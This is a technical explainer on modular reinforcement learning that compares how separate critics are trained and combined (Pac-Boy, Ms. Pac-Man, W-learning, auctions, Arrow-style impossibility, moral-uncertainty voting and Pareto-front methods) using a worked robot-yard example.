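Laroche and colleagues compared the learning rules in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions, 75 of which each have an even chance of holding a fruit worth 1 point. Two ghosts move at random, and the player loses 10 points for each contact with one. A perfect player would average about 37.5 points, and a random one scores around −80. The game has about $10^{28}$ states, but a simple table is enough for each critic because a fruit critic takes only the player's position as input and a ghost critic takes only the positions of the player and one ghost.

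Laroche and colleagues also tried critics that evaluate a player who moves at random. Because every critic evaluates the same fixed policy, their values sum to that policy's value for the total reward. This rule therefore produces no attractors, and acting greedily on the sum is at least as good as moving at random. But a random player near a ghost is in serious danger, so the critics underestimate the value of going there. Laroche and colleagues remark that an agent trained like this would avoid crossing a bridge.

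At a discount factor of 0.9, the local-greedy player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It scored only slightly better than a simple linear learner. The shared-policy player was near-optimal at the same discount factor, while the random-policy player rarely ate all the fruit. A deep Q-network (DQN), a single neural network trained by Q-learning on the total reward, stopped improving at about 20 points.

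Yet the best player was local-greedy, with the discount factor cut to 0.4. It learned slightly faster than the shared-policy player and tended to finish games 20 turns sooner. Heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze, so looking only a few steps ahead does little harm. The local-greedy ghost critics also had an advantage in close encounters, because they assumed the player would dodge. The shared-policy ghost critics had no information about the fruit, so they couldn't predict the player's next move, which made the player more cautious.

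Adding random noise to every reward made the short horizon a weakness. A fruit five steps further away counts for 59% as much at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 1% as much at 0.4, where even slight noise can hide it. The shared-policy player at 0.9 did better under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 than the local-greedy player at 0.4 did under noise of 0.01.

Laroche and colleagues also report very good results from combining local-greedy learning for the ghosts with shared-policy learning for the fruit, even at high discount factors. Ghosts only push the player away, so their critics have no competing goals and can't produce the kind of stalemate that fruit critics do.

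### When the priorities change

After the weights change, shared-policy critics still estimate values under the old policy until they have learned the new one. Local-greedy critics don't have this problem, because the best way to get food is the same however much weight the robot gives to water.

A constructed example shows how this can matter. The robot stands outside a courtyard. If it goes in, it can take 10 units of food or 10 of water on the next step, but not both. It can instead drink 4 units of water from a puddle outside, which ends the episode. At first the weights are 2 for food and 1 for water, so the robot goes in and eats. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its shared-policy critics value going in at 9 for food and 0 for water. Then the day turns hot, and the weights change to 1 for food and 3 for water.

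| Estimate at the new weights | Enter courtyard | Drink from puddle | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old shared-policy critics | 9 | 12 | Puddle |
| Local-greedy critics | 36 | 12 | Courtyard |
| Correct value | 27 | 12 | Courtyard |

The shared-policy robot drinks from the puddle because its water critic has learned that the robot never drinks in the courtyard, which was true until the weights changed. To correct the estimate, the robot has to enter the courtyard again as an experiment or replay an old visit from memory. The local-greedy critics' estimate is too high because it counts both the food and the water, but in this case it leads to the right choice immediately.

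Generalized policy improvement, the method that picks the best action under any policy in a stored library, gets both the choice and the number right here. Under a stored policy that always goes for water, entering is worth 0 for food and 9 for water, or 27 at the new weights. If the library contains the best policy $\pi_i$ for each component, and no weight is negative, the three quantities always come in the same order:

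$$\max_i \sum_j w_j Q_j^{\pi_i}(s,a) \;\le\; Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_j w_j \max_{\pi} Q_j^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The left side is the estimate from the library, $Q^*$ is the correct value under the best overall policy, and the right side is the local-greedy sum. The library estimate can't exceed the value that some single policy achieves. But computing it requires the value of every component under every stored policy, so ten components with one policy each would take a hundred value functions instead of ten.

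### Soft values that combine exactly

Some methods avoid the question of who will choose later actions by changing what the agent maximizes. The agent has a baseline way of behaving, such as wandering at random, and receives a penalty that grows as its probabilities move further from that baseline. Researchers call this entropy regularization, and they call the resulting values "soft" because the best policy shifts probability towards good actions instead of committing entirely to one.

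For an important class of these problems there is a useful change of variable. Let $V(s)$ be the best achievable value from state $s$, with the cost of departing from the baseline included, and define the *desirability* as $z(s) = e^{V(s)}$. With no discounting, and with suitable units for reward,

$$z(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}\left[\,e^{\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{\text{final}}}\,\right]$$

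This formula contains no maximum. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025), which states the formula in terms of costs, points out that an agent can estimate desirability just by sampling what happens under the baseline.

Averages over a fixed baseline add up, and in 2009 Emanuel Todorov used this fact to combine solved problems into new ones. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives the conditions. The problems must have the same states, the same baseline dynamics and the same rewards along the way, and may differ only in the reward at the end. If the exponentiated final reward of a new problem is $\alpha$ times that of the first plus $\beta$ times that of the second, then

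$$z_{\text{new}}(s) = \alpha\,z_1(s) + \beta\,z_2(s)$$

everywhere, with no further learning. The best policy for the new problem also follows directly. *Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) derives it as a blend of the old controllers, in which each one's share is proportional to its weighted desirability in the current state. If food has a weighted desirability of 3 and water of 1, the food controller gets three quarters of the say. As the robot nears the tap, the balance shifts to water.

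In the soft problem, each desirability assumes that later actions follow the baseline, not that one critic will choose them. The weights can therefore change freely, and no attractor can arise from adding values that assume incompatible futures. Random-policy critics have the same advantage, but acting on them usually only roughly approximates the best policy, whereas the combined policy in the soft problem is optimal.

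The difficulty is that it is optimal for a different objective. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) shows that the combined final cost is in general the logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentials. It covers a whole family of control problems, and the ordinary weighted sum of final costs appears at only one setting of the family's parameter. To see what this changes, treat the numbers in the yard table as final rewards and give food and water a weight of one half each. The feeder's combined reward is

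$$\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{6} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{1}\right) \approx 5.31$$

and so is the tap's, while the shed's is exactly 5. The robot that simply added food and water preferred the shed by 10 to 7. The soft combination prefers the feeder or the tap. It rewards getting a lot of food or a lot of water, while the sum rewards getting both. A designer who wants the sum can't get it just by adding desirabilities.

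### Ms. Pac-Man and the random policy

The best-known success of separate critics is in Ms. Pac-Man, reported in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* by Harm van Seijen's team at Microsoft, which included Laroche and Fatemi. The architecture splits the game's reward by object, so every pellet, fruit and ghost has its own value function, and the agent takes the action with the highest total across these functions.

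| Player | Average score, fixed start | Average score, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with the same object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

A3C is a standard actor-critic method, which the team ran for 800 million frames against about 150 million for their own agent. They gave one version of A3C the positions of the objects as separate input channels and found that it hardly helped, so the advantage didn't come from skipping the work of reading the screen. But their agent had other help too. It learned separately for each of the game's four maps, used hand-set weights for the different kinds of object, and had extra heads to make it explore. Without any exploration it did very poorly. The result is strong evidence for the whole package and weaker evidence for splitting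 the reward as such. (The team also reached the maximum possible score of 999,990, but with an added head that memorized successful sequences of moves and replayed them from the same fixed start.)

Later papers often describe the architecture as local-greedy. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), for instance, gives its training rule with each head's own best next action. The original paper presents that rule first, but the agent that set the Ms. Pac-Man record used a different one. It learned close to 1,800 general value functions, each of which estimates how readily a randomly moving player would reach one position in a maze. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) correctly describes this method as "mean bootstrapping", in which a critic updates on the average over next actions instead of the maximum. The scores therefore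 show that an agent can play very well using values that describe a policy it would never follow, but not that local-greedy learning works at this scale.

The team tested both rules on a smaller task, in which an agent collects five fruits placed among ten possible locations on a ten-by-ten grid. The split agent did best with critics that estimate values under a random policy. A DQN with an identical network did best with the usual optimal values as its target, but still learned clearly less well than the split agent. Limiting each head's input to the player's position and the relevant fruit improved the split agent but made the DQN worse.

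Adding values brought back a problem of scale. As the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned, its score rose to about 10,000 and then began to fall. When only a few pellets were left, the ghosts' negative values outweighed everything else, so the agent couldn't finish levels. The team fixed this by rescaling the combined point-scoring values to lie between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghosts' weight to match.

### How worse values can be easier to learn

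A learner has limited experience, and a target that would give perfect play if learned exactly may be too complicated to learn in the time available. Laroche and colleagues isolated this effect by removing trial and error altogether. They placed five fruits on a five-by-five grid, calculated exact values for 1,000 states, and trained a neural network to reproduce them. The correct value depends on the best order in which to visit the fruits, and five fruits can be visited in 120 orders. The local-greedy value needs only the distance $d_i$ to each fruit:

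$$V_{\text{local}}(s) = \sum_i \gamma^{d_i}$$

With perfect values, the correct target gave much better play than the local-greedy target, but with networks trained on 1,000 examples, the local-greedy target gave better play. Splitting the local-greedy target into one output per fruit sped up learning further. The local-greedy target's advantage tended to collapse as the discount factor approached 1 and attractors became dominant.

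Local-greedy targets are also steadier. When a shared-policy agent's policy changes, the correct value of each component changes, and the critics have to update their estimates. A local-greedy food critic's target stays the same throughout because it doesn't depend on what the water critic has learned.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) suggests that conflict between critics can also make an agent explore. Each simulated agent had to keep four steadily falling internal levels, comparable to hunger or thirst, near a target of 5. A grid held four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. One agent was a DQN with a single reward for reducing its overall need. The other had four local-greedy critics, one per need, and chose actions by summing their values. Both had about 1.09 million trainable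 parameters and the same inputs, so the modular agent's advantage didn't come from having fewer inputs.

Dulberg and colleagues varied how long each agent acted partly at random at the start, from a single step to 10,000 steps. The DQN needed a long period of random action to do well. The modular agent did as well as the best DQNs, or better, with almost none. They explain that when one critic, such as the one for food, has the most influence over the agent's actions, exploiting what that critic has learned also serves as exploration for the others. The agent goes to places the other critics wouldn't have led it to, and they learn from the experience.

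Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had met. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the DQN didn't clearly recover. But the modules' rewards didn't add up to the DQN's. Each module's need was the square of its own distance from the target, while the DQN's was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances. A level stuck 15 units from its target therefore contributes $15^4 = 50{,}625$ to the DQN's sum, far more than the other levels. If those three are each 1 unit off, correcting one of them earns a module a reward of 1 but earns the DQN only about 0.002. Some of the modular agent's robustness may therefore come from its reward formula and not from having separate critics.

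Both agents also used a discount factor of 0.5, which the experimenters chose because it suited the DQN best. At 0.5, a reward ten steps later counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so the test provides little evidence about long horizons, where local-greedy critics are most likely to get stuck.

The follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same benefits in more varied environments. It also reports that modular agents coped better as the number of conflicting needs grew, and attributes their robustness to built-in exploration and more efficient representations.

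Other researchers have favoured the shared policy for agents that add their critics' values. Simpkins and Isbell recommend Sarsa for such agents, though their own learned arbiter, which picks a module instead of adding values, did equally well with either update rule. The 2021 paper on multi-dimensional rewards describes RD², a 2020 successor to the Hybrid Reward Architecture. RD² also has one head per reward, but it updates every head using the next action that is best for the sum. Agent57 (2020) updates its game and novelty networks the same way. Such deep networks usually give every critic the whole screen, which removes much of the reason for accepting local-greedy values.

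## Choosing one action when critics disagree

Accurate critics can still disagree. Suppose the yard robot has a critic for warmth as well as the ones for food and water, and can go to one of three places. The feeder (A) is in the shade, the shed (B) has a little of everything, and the tap (C) is in the sun. The estimates are again invented.

| Action | Food critic | Water critic | Warmth critic |
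|---|---|---|---|
| A: feeder | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B: shed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: tap | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An arbiter has to turn these nine numbers into one action. The next table shows which action each of five arbiters chooses, first with these estimates and then with all the food critic's values divided by ten, as they would be if another programmer had measured food in larger units.

| Arbiter | Choice | Choice after the division |
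|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | A | C |
| Majority vote | C | C |
| Best worst case | B | A |
| Control by the critic with most to lose | A | C |
| Auction with honest bids | A | C |

### Sums, votes and worst cases

The weighted sum picks

$$\arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

With equal weights, summing the critics' values gives A 12, B 9 and C 8. Russell and Zimdars used this method, and with shared-policy critics it leads to the best policy for the total reward. It needs a value from every critic for every action, all in comparable units. It typically fails by choosing an action that has a good total but is disastrous for one critic. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, describes a module in a state from which it can never recover if the agent ignores it now. If enough other modules each have a little to gain, an agent that sums the values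 ignores it anyway. Humphrys also expected agents that try to satisfy most of their modules to dither and not pursue any goal to the end.

A majority vote needs only each critic's favourite action, $a_i$, and picks the action with the most first choices:

$$\arg\max_a\ \#\{\,i : a_i = a\,\}$$

C wins by two votes to one. Voting doesn't account for how much each critic has at stake, so C would still win if the feeder were worth 1,000 to the food critic. Comparing the actions in pairs uses more of each critic's ranking, but it can leave no winner. Suppose the food critic ranks the feeder first, then the shed, then the tap. The water critic ranks the tap first, then the feeder, then the shed, and the warmth critic ranks the shed first, then the tap, then the feeder. The feeder then beats the shed by two votes to one, the shed beats the tap, and the tap beats the feeder. Cohen introduces this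 paradox in *Social Choice* with a class choosing whether to meet at 9, 10 or 11.

The best-worst-case rule looks at the least satisfied critic for each action:

$$\arg\max_a \min_i Q_i(s,a)$$

The lowest values are 1 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C, so the robot goes to the shed. This rule requires the critics to share a zero as well as a unit. If the food critic's values were all five points lower, at 5, −2 and −5, the robot would go to the feeder instead. If one critic is so pessimistic that it values every action at around −50, its value is always the lowest, so even small differences among its values determine the robot's choice.

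### Control by the critic with most to lose

Humphrys proposed giving control to the module that would lose most without it. Each module proposes its favourite action $a_i$ with a weight $W_i$, and the agent takes the proposal with the highest weight. While another module is in control, module $i$ adjusts its weight towards the loss it is suffering:

$$W_i(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W_i(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,Q_i(s,a_i) - \big(r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s',b)\big)\big]$$

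The bracket is the value the module predicted for its own proposal minus the value it received. The weight of the module in control is not updated. Its expected loss is zero, so updates would lower its weight until another module took control, and control would keep switching between modules.

In this method, called W-learning, a module can learn its loss from its own rewards without estimating what the other modules' actions are worth. If the modules share a list of actions, each can calculate its loss directly from its Q-values, as $Q_i(s,a_i) - Q_i(s,a_k)$ when module $k$ is in control. Humphrys calls this version Negotiated W-learning. A random module leads first, and another takes over whenever its loss exceeds the leader's weight. If the water critic leads in our example, the robot is about to go to the tap. The food critic would lose 10, so it takes over. The water and warmth critics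 would lose only 3 each if the robot went to the feeder, so neither takes over from the food critic.

A simpler rule gives control to the module with the highest Q-value. Humphrys compares it with the most-to-lose rule in an example where one module's Q-values for two actions are 1.1 and 1, and another's are 0 and 0.9. The simpler rule takes the first action because 1.1 is the highest value, and the modules get a total of 1.1. The most-to-lose rule takes the second action, because the second module would lose 0.9 under the first action, while the first module would lose only 0.1 under the second. The total is then 1.9. In his thesis, Humphrys attributes the difference to consultation, meaning that the most-to-lose rule takes into account how bad the other modules' actions would be for each module.

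But the most-to-lose rule always picks some module's favourite action, so it can't send the robot to the shed. It also considers only the largest single loss, so a hundred modules that would lose 2 each can't outweigh one that would lose 3. The negotiated version's choice can also depend on which module leads first, because it moves from one leader to the next without comparing all the losses at once.

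Humphrys tested several of these rules on a simulated house robot that had to clean up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its charger.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One Q-learner for the whole task | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, each module observing part of the state | 13.4 |
| Learned switch between modules | 13.6 |
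| W-learning, weights based on the full state | 14.9 |
| Highest Q-value takes control | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

Negotiation took an average of 2.3 rounds per step. The scores show that competing modules can do well, but they don't isolate the effect of the rule. The single Q-learner had to use neural networks, while the modules' inputs were small enough for exact tables. Humphrys also used a genetic algorithm to set the modules' reward sizes for the W-learning and highest-value methods, which gave those methods an advantage over the learned switch. He described the sum but didn't test it.

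### Auctions and learned arbiters

Modules can bid for control in an auction. In the 2026 paper *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, each objective has its own policy, which outputs an action and a bid. The winning policy acts for a fixed number of steps. The method caps bids, and it penalizes bidding so that policies bid high only when their action is critical.

The arbiter needs only one action and one bid from each module. If every critic in the yard bids exactly what it stands to lose, the food critic bids 10 and the others bid 3 each, which gives the same result as the most-to-lose rule. With a cap of 3, all three bids would be equal and would no longer show that the food critic had more at stake. The water and warmth critics both prefer the tap, so each does better if the other pays for it. A long turn also lets the winner stay in control after the situation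 has changed.

The learned arbiter in Simpkins and Isbell's bunny estimates a value for handing control to each module and picks

$$\arg\max_i Q_{\text{arbiter}}(s,i)$$

The arbiter needs each module's highest-valued action and a reward of its own. In the yard it would choose A or C, depending on that reward. Dividing the food critic's values by ten would make no difference, because the critic's highest-valued action would stay the same. If the arbiter has to observe the full state, much of the saving from small modules disappears. Even then, its table has one entry per module for each state instead of one per action, so with two modules and four actions it is half the size of an ordinary Q-learner's.

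Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the bunny's arbiter was robust to changes of scale but learned slowly and settled on poor policies. In their version of the task, the predator follows the bunny almost everywhere. Giving the food module full control can get the bunny killed, while giving it to the predator module means that the bunny doesn't eat. Their own arbiter learns a set of weights for each state and then takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

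$$\arg\max_a \sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a)$$

This arbiter learned good policies on the bunny task, a racetrack and the Atari game *Qbert*, even with badly mismatched reward scales. Gupta and colleagues deliberately chose scales at which the plain sum did poorly. After they tuned the scales, the sum did well on the bunny task but still failed on *Qbert*, probably because a module's importance in that game changes from state to state. An ordinary deep Q-learner eventually matched the new arbiter in these tests, so the main gain was faster learning.

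Learning the weights lets an agent find some compromises, but not all of them. In our example, the shed beats the feeder only if the combined weight of water and warmth is more than 3.5 times the weight of food. The shed beats the tap only if that combined weight is less than 3 times the weight of food, so no set of non-negative weights ranks the shed above both.

### Why separately built modules have no common scale

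Rescaling a module's rewards doesn't change which actions it values most, so its task doesn't determine the scale. Humphrys's learned switch used only the modules' proposed actions, so he could set every module's reward to 1, and 0.5 would have produced the same behaviour. But in W-learning, a module with rewards of 1 and 0 has ten times the losses of one with rewards of 0.1 and 0, and it wins control more often.

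The food critic's 10 is therefore evidence that food matters more than water only if somebody has decided how many units on one critic's scale equal a unit on the other's. A programmer who builds both modules can make that decision, perhaps without noticing, but two programmers who work separately can't, because neither has seen the other's numbers. When we divided the food critic's values by ten, four of the five arbiters sent the robot somewhere else, although nothing in the yard had changed.

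### An impossibility result for arbiters

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that no arbiter can fully solve this problem if the modules have conflicting goals. They treat the modules as voters and apply a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about group decisions. Simpkins and Isbell list the properties that an ideal arbiter would have:

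- *Universality*: it can handle any possible set of modules.
- *Unanimity*: if every module prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- *Scale invariance*: rescaling one module's Q-values doesn't change the choice.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no module always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no arbiter can have all five.

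Independence means that when the arbiter compares A with B, it can use only each module's values for A and B. If each module's unit and zero point are arbitrary, a gap of 10 between those values means no more than a gap of 0.1, so the arbiter can use only which action each module prefers. It is then limited to votes between pairs of actions, which can produce cycles like the one in the yard.

Each arbiter gives up at least one condition.

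| Arbiter | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Scale invariance |
| Best worst case | Scale invariance |
| Most to lose, or an auction with honest bids | Scale invariance and independence |
| Majority vote on first choices | Independence |
| Majority vote on pairs | Universality, since a cycle has no winner |
| Learned arbiter that picks a module | Non-dictatorship, if the arbiter counts as a module |

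The most-to-lose rule fails independence because each critic proposes only its favourite action. If a second feeder (D) is added, worth 10.5 for food but −20 for both water and warmth, the food critic proposes D instead of A. The water and warmth critics would each lose 24 under D, so they take control and the robot goes to the tap (C). Adding D has changed the robot's choice from A to C, even though the robot doesn't choose D.

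Bhat and colleagues recommended a "benevolent dictator", a special module that makes the final choice, and Simpkins and Isbell built one. Simpkins and Isbell write that the other four conditions then hold by Arrow's theorem, but the theorem doesn't imply that giving up one condition makes the rest hold. Their arbiter can fail independence in the same way. If the food module switches from proposing A to proposing D, an arbiter that would have accepted A may reject D.

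Humphrys, in *Full list of action selection methods*, considers only rules built from maxima, minima and sums, but a rule can also use products. Multiplying the three values in each row gives 10 for A, 27 for B and 0 for C, so the shed wins. Dividing the food critic's values by ten makes the products 1, 2.7 and 0, and the shed still wins. For positive values, the product meets the other four conditions as listed, but it gives up universality. It needs a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to each of the food critic's values makes the products 20, 117 and 160, and the tap wins. The product also makes no sense with negative values, because two bad outcomes would multiply into a good one.

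A designer can avoid the theorem's result by fixing exchange rates, such as how much water a unit of food is worth. The scales are then no longer arbitrary, and the weighted sum meets the other four conditions. But those rates can't come from the modules. Humphrys's genetic algorithm found them by testing whole robots against an overall score, and Gupta and colleagues tuned the scales for the plain sum by searching over many combinations. Simpkins and Isbell's arbiter has no explicit rates, but its hand-written reward sets the trade-off between food and safety. In each case somebody had to decide what the whole agent was for. The rates apply only to the modules they were set for, so a designer who installs a food module with different units has to set them again.

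### Voting between moral theories

Sometimes a designer cannot justify any exchange rate between the critics' values. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Under utilitarianism, whether an action is right depends on the total harm and benefit that follow, while under deontological theories it depends on rules, such as a rule against actively harming somebody. Each theory has its own reward function and a *credence* $C_i$, the probability that the agent or its designer assigns to that theory being right. Weighting the rewards by credence and adding them up works only if the rewards share a scale. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory to have influence in proportion to its credence, whatever units its rewards are in.

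*Nash voting*, one of two proposed methods, gives every theory the same voting budget for an episode. At each step, each theory votes for or against each action, and larger votes use up more of its budget. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory is a separate learner that tries to maximize its own reward, so training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where no theory can gain by changing only its own strategy.

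*Variance voting* removes this freedom. It sets each theory's vote equal to its Q-values, after adjusting for their spread:

$$v_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \bar{Q}_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\bar{Q}_i(s)$ is the theory's average value across the actions in that state, and $\sigma_i$ is the square root of its average variance across the states the agent meets. A tiny added constant prevents division by zero. As in Nash voting, the agent multiplies each theory's vote by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The Q-values come from shared-policy learning, because they would be too high if each theory's were calculated as though that theory chose every later action.

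Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on small grid versions of the trolley problem. In the classic case, a trolley is about to hit $X$ people, and the agent can divert it to hit one other person instead. The utilitarian theory assigns −1 to diverting the trolley and −$X$ to doing nothing, while the deontological theory assigns −1 to diverting it and 0 to doing nothing. As $X$ grows, a lower credence in utilitarianism should be enough to justify diverting the trolley. With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because both theories used their whole voting budget on the one decision. When each episode contained two dilemmas, with the stakes of the second unknown in advance, the theories began to save votes if the first was minor. Variance voting responded to the stakes even with one dilemma, because it divides each theory's values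 by their average spread across situations, so an unusually large gap still produces a stronger vote than usual.

Another test added a middle option.

| Theory | Push a large man onto the track | Divert the trolley into 2 people | Let it hit $X$ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −$X$ |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice, but it avoids the worst outcome for both when $X$ is large. Nash voting almost never chose this compromise. The learners sometimes reached it when they trained without knowing which opponent they faced, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the reason they otherwise rarely did. Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close.

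Variance voting failed a different test, in which Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic trolley problem. The action was worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one, so it was never the best choice under either. But adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. This happened because the new action increased the spread of the utilitarian theory's values much more than the deontological theory's, which weakened the utilitarian votes on all other actions. Adding the action did not affect Nash voting.

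We can reproduce this effect in the yard by treating our first table as the robot's only state. With equal credences, the food critic's vote for A over C has a strength of 10/4.19, or about 2.4. The water and warmth critics each vote for C over A with a strength of 3/1.25, also about 2.4. Their combined strength is about 4.8, so the robot goes to the tap. Dividing the food critic's values by ten doesn't change this choice. But if we add a pit worth −1 to the food critic and −20 to each of the others, the food critic's vote falls only to about 2.3, while the combined vote of the other two falls to 0.6, and the robot goes to the feeder.

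So variance voting still uses exchange rates. Once the spreads settle, it is a weighted sum with weights of about $C_i/\sigma_i$. The rates depend on the available actions and on the situations the agent meets, which depend on the agent's policy. The spreads did settle in the experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which they cannot.

### When a module gains by misreporting

Under the plain sum, the robot goes to the feeder, which is worth 1 to the water critic. If the water critic reported 10 for the tap instead of 4, the tap's total would rise to 14, above the feeder's 12, and the robot would go to the tap, which is truly worth 4 to the water critic. The food critic could exaggerate too. Suppose reports have to lie between 0 and 10, and every critic gives 10 to its favourite and 0 to everything else. The totals are then 10 for the feeder, 0 for the shed and 20 for the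 tap. The sum is now a majority vote and no longer reflects how much each critic has at stake.

Other rules reward other kinds of misreporting. Under the best-worst-case rule, the food critic can send the robot to the feeder instead of the shed by reporting −1 for the shed. Under the most-to-lose rule with the second feeder, the food critic does better by proposing A instead of its favourite. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if a deterministic rule can produce at least three outcomes and the voters can have any preferences, then either one voter always determines the outcome or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

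Whether a module learns to exploit such an opportunity depends on how it learns what to report. In Nash voting, each theory learns whatever votes bring it the most reward, so even a slight preference for one action can produce the largest possible vote, as happened with the trolleys. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest, but didn't test, that a theory could steer the agent into situations with high stakes for its rivals so that they use up their budgets. The bid penalties in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* address the incentive to exaggerate, but whether honest bidding is a module's best strategy depends on the exact penalty and on what the other modules do.

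A value head that learns only to predict has no such incentive, because its update contains no bonus for winning control. If the water critic's estimate for the tap rose from 4 to 10 and the robot went there, the update would lower the estimate again to reflect the water the robot found. The modules that Humphrys calls selfish also work this way. Each learns to predict its own rewards and losses, and the arbiter uses those predictions unchanged. Such a head can still make errors that resemble exaggeration, as the local-greedy critics did when they kept the robot waiting between its feeder and its tap.

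The incentive to exaggerate can return through selection, even if no module learns to bid. Suppose a designer trains many versions of the water critic and keeps the ones that collect the most water. Versions that overestimate the value of water would win control more often and collect more water, so the designer would keep them. Humphrys's genetic algorithm also changed how strongly each module competed for control, but it scored the whole robot, so a module that exaggerated at the others' expense would usually have lowered the score.

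## Objectives that a weighted sum cannot express

Even if every critic is accurate and the designer knows how to compare food with water, adding the critics' values can be the wrong rule. Suppose, in a new example, that the robot can visit one place a day and its owner wants it to end each day with enough food and enough water, so extra food can't make up for a lack of water. The shed provides 4 units of food and 4 of water, written (4, 4), while the feeder provides (10, 0) and the tap (0, 10). The owner scores each day by the smaller of the two amounts, which is 4 at the shed and 0 at the other two places.

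No weighted sum with positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ makes the robot choose the shed. The shed scores $4(w_1+w_2)$, while the feeder scores $10w_1$ and the tap $10w_2$. The higher of those two scores is at least their average, $5(w_1+w_2)$, which is more than the shed's score. The weights only determine whether the robot goes to the feeder or the tap.

### Pareto fronts

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a policy's return is a vector with one entry per objective. One return *dominates* another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, so (5, 4) dominates (4, 4) but (10, 0) does not. The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable returns that no other achievable return dominates. If the robot must pick one place and go there every day, the shed, the feeder and the tap all lie on its Pareto front.

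On a graph of food against water, the shed lies in a dent in the Pareto front, below the straight line from the feeder to the tap. No choice of weights gives such a point the highest score. In a standard test problem, a submarine must trade off the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that weighted sums can find only four of the problem's ten Pareto-optimal policies.

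The dent disappears if only averages matter and the robot can randomize. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between the feeder and the tap gets (5, 5) on average, which dominates (4, 4). Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, start from the general result that, with finitely many states and actions, the average returns of randomized policies fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents.

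A weighted sum also handles flat faces poorly. With equal weights, the feeder, the tap and every mixture of the two score the same. If the weights differ even slightly, the robot always goes to the same place. A designer who tries many weightings will therefore find (10, 0) and (0, 10) but will probably miss (5, 5).

### Learning one trade-off or all of them

If the designer knows the owner's utility function in advance, the robot needs only one policy. Otherwise it can learn a set of policies that cover the Pareto front, or a single policy that takes the owner's preference weights as an extra input. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) uses the example of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose user can favour speed or energy saving. Long leaps make it faster but use more energy than short strides. To find out which behaviours produce a trade-off, *TREX* groups similar stretches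 of movement, retrains a policy without one group, and measures the effect on each objective. If speed falls while energy saving improves, the missing behaviour was part of the trade-off. If both get worse, the remaining training data may be poorer.

Kubo and colleagues train a single policy that takes preference weights $\omega_k$ as an input. Their utility function, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, depends on how far each average return $J_k$ falls short of an ideal value $I_k$:

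$$u(J,\omega) = -\tau \log \sum_k \exp\left(\frac{\omega_k\,(I_k - J_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

When the smoothing parameter $\tau$ is small, this is close to minus the largest weighted shortfall. If the ideal in the yard is (10, 10), equal weights give (5, 5). Weights of 0.6 for food and 0.4 for water give (6, 4), which the robot achieves by visiting the feeder on six days out of ten. A weighted sum with those 0.6 and 0.4 weights would always choose the feeder.

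Kubo and colleagues prove that each set of positive weights selects exactly one average return, that this return is on the Pareto front, and that every point on the front has a set of weights that selects it. If no weight falls below a fixed minimum, a small change in the weights changes the selected return only slightly. The proofs cover only problems small enough for exact tables, not the neural networks in the experiments.

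The experiments on discrete actions ranked six methods on each of eight benchmark tasks, with lower ranks being better. *Hypervolume* measures how much of the space of possible returns the learned policies dominate, relative to a fixed reference point. In the yard, with (0, 0) as the reference, the feeder and the tap alone cover no area, and adding the shed covers 4 × 4 = 16. *Expected utility* averages how well the learned policies serve a range of preferences.

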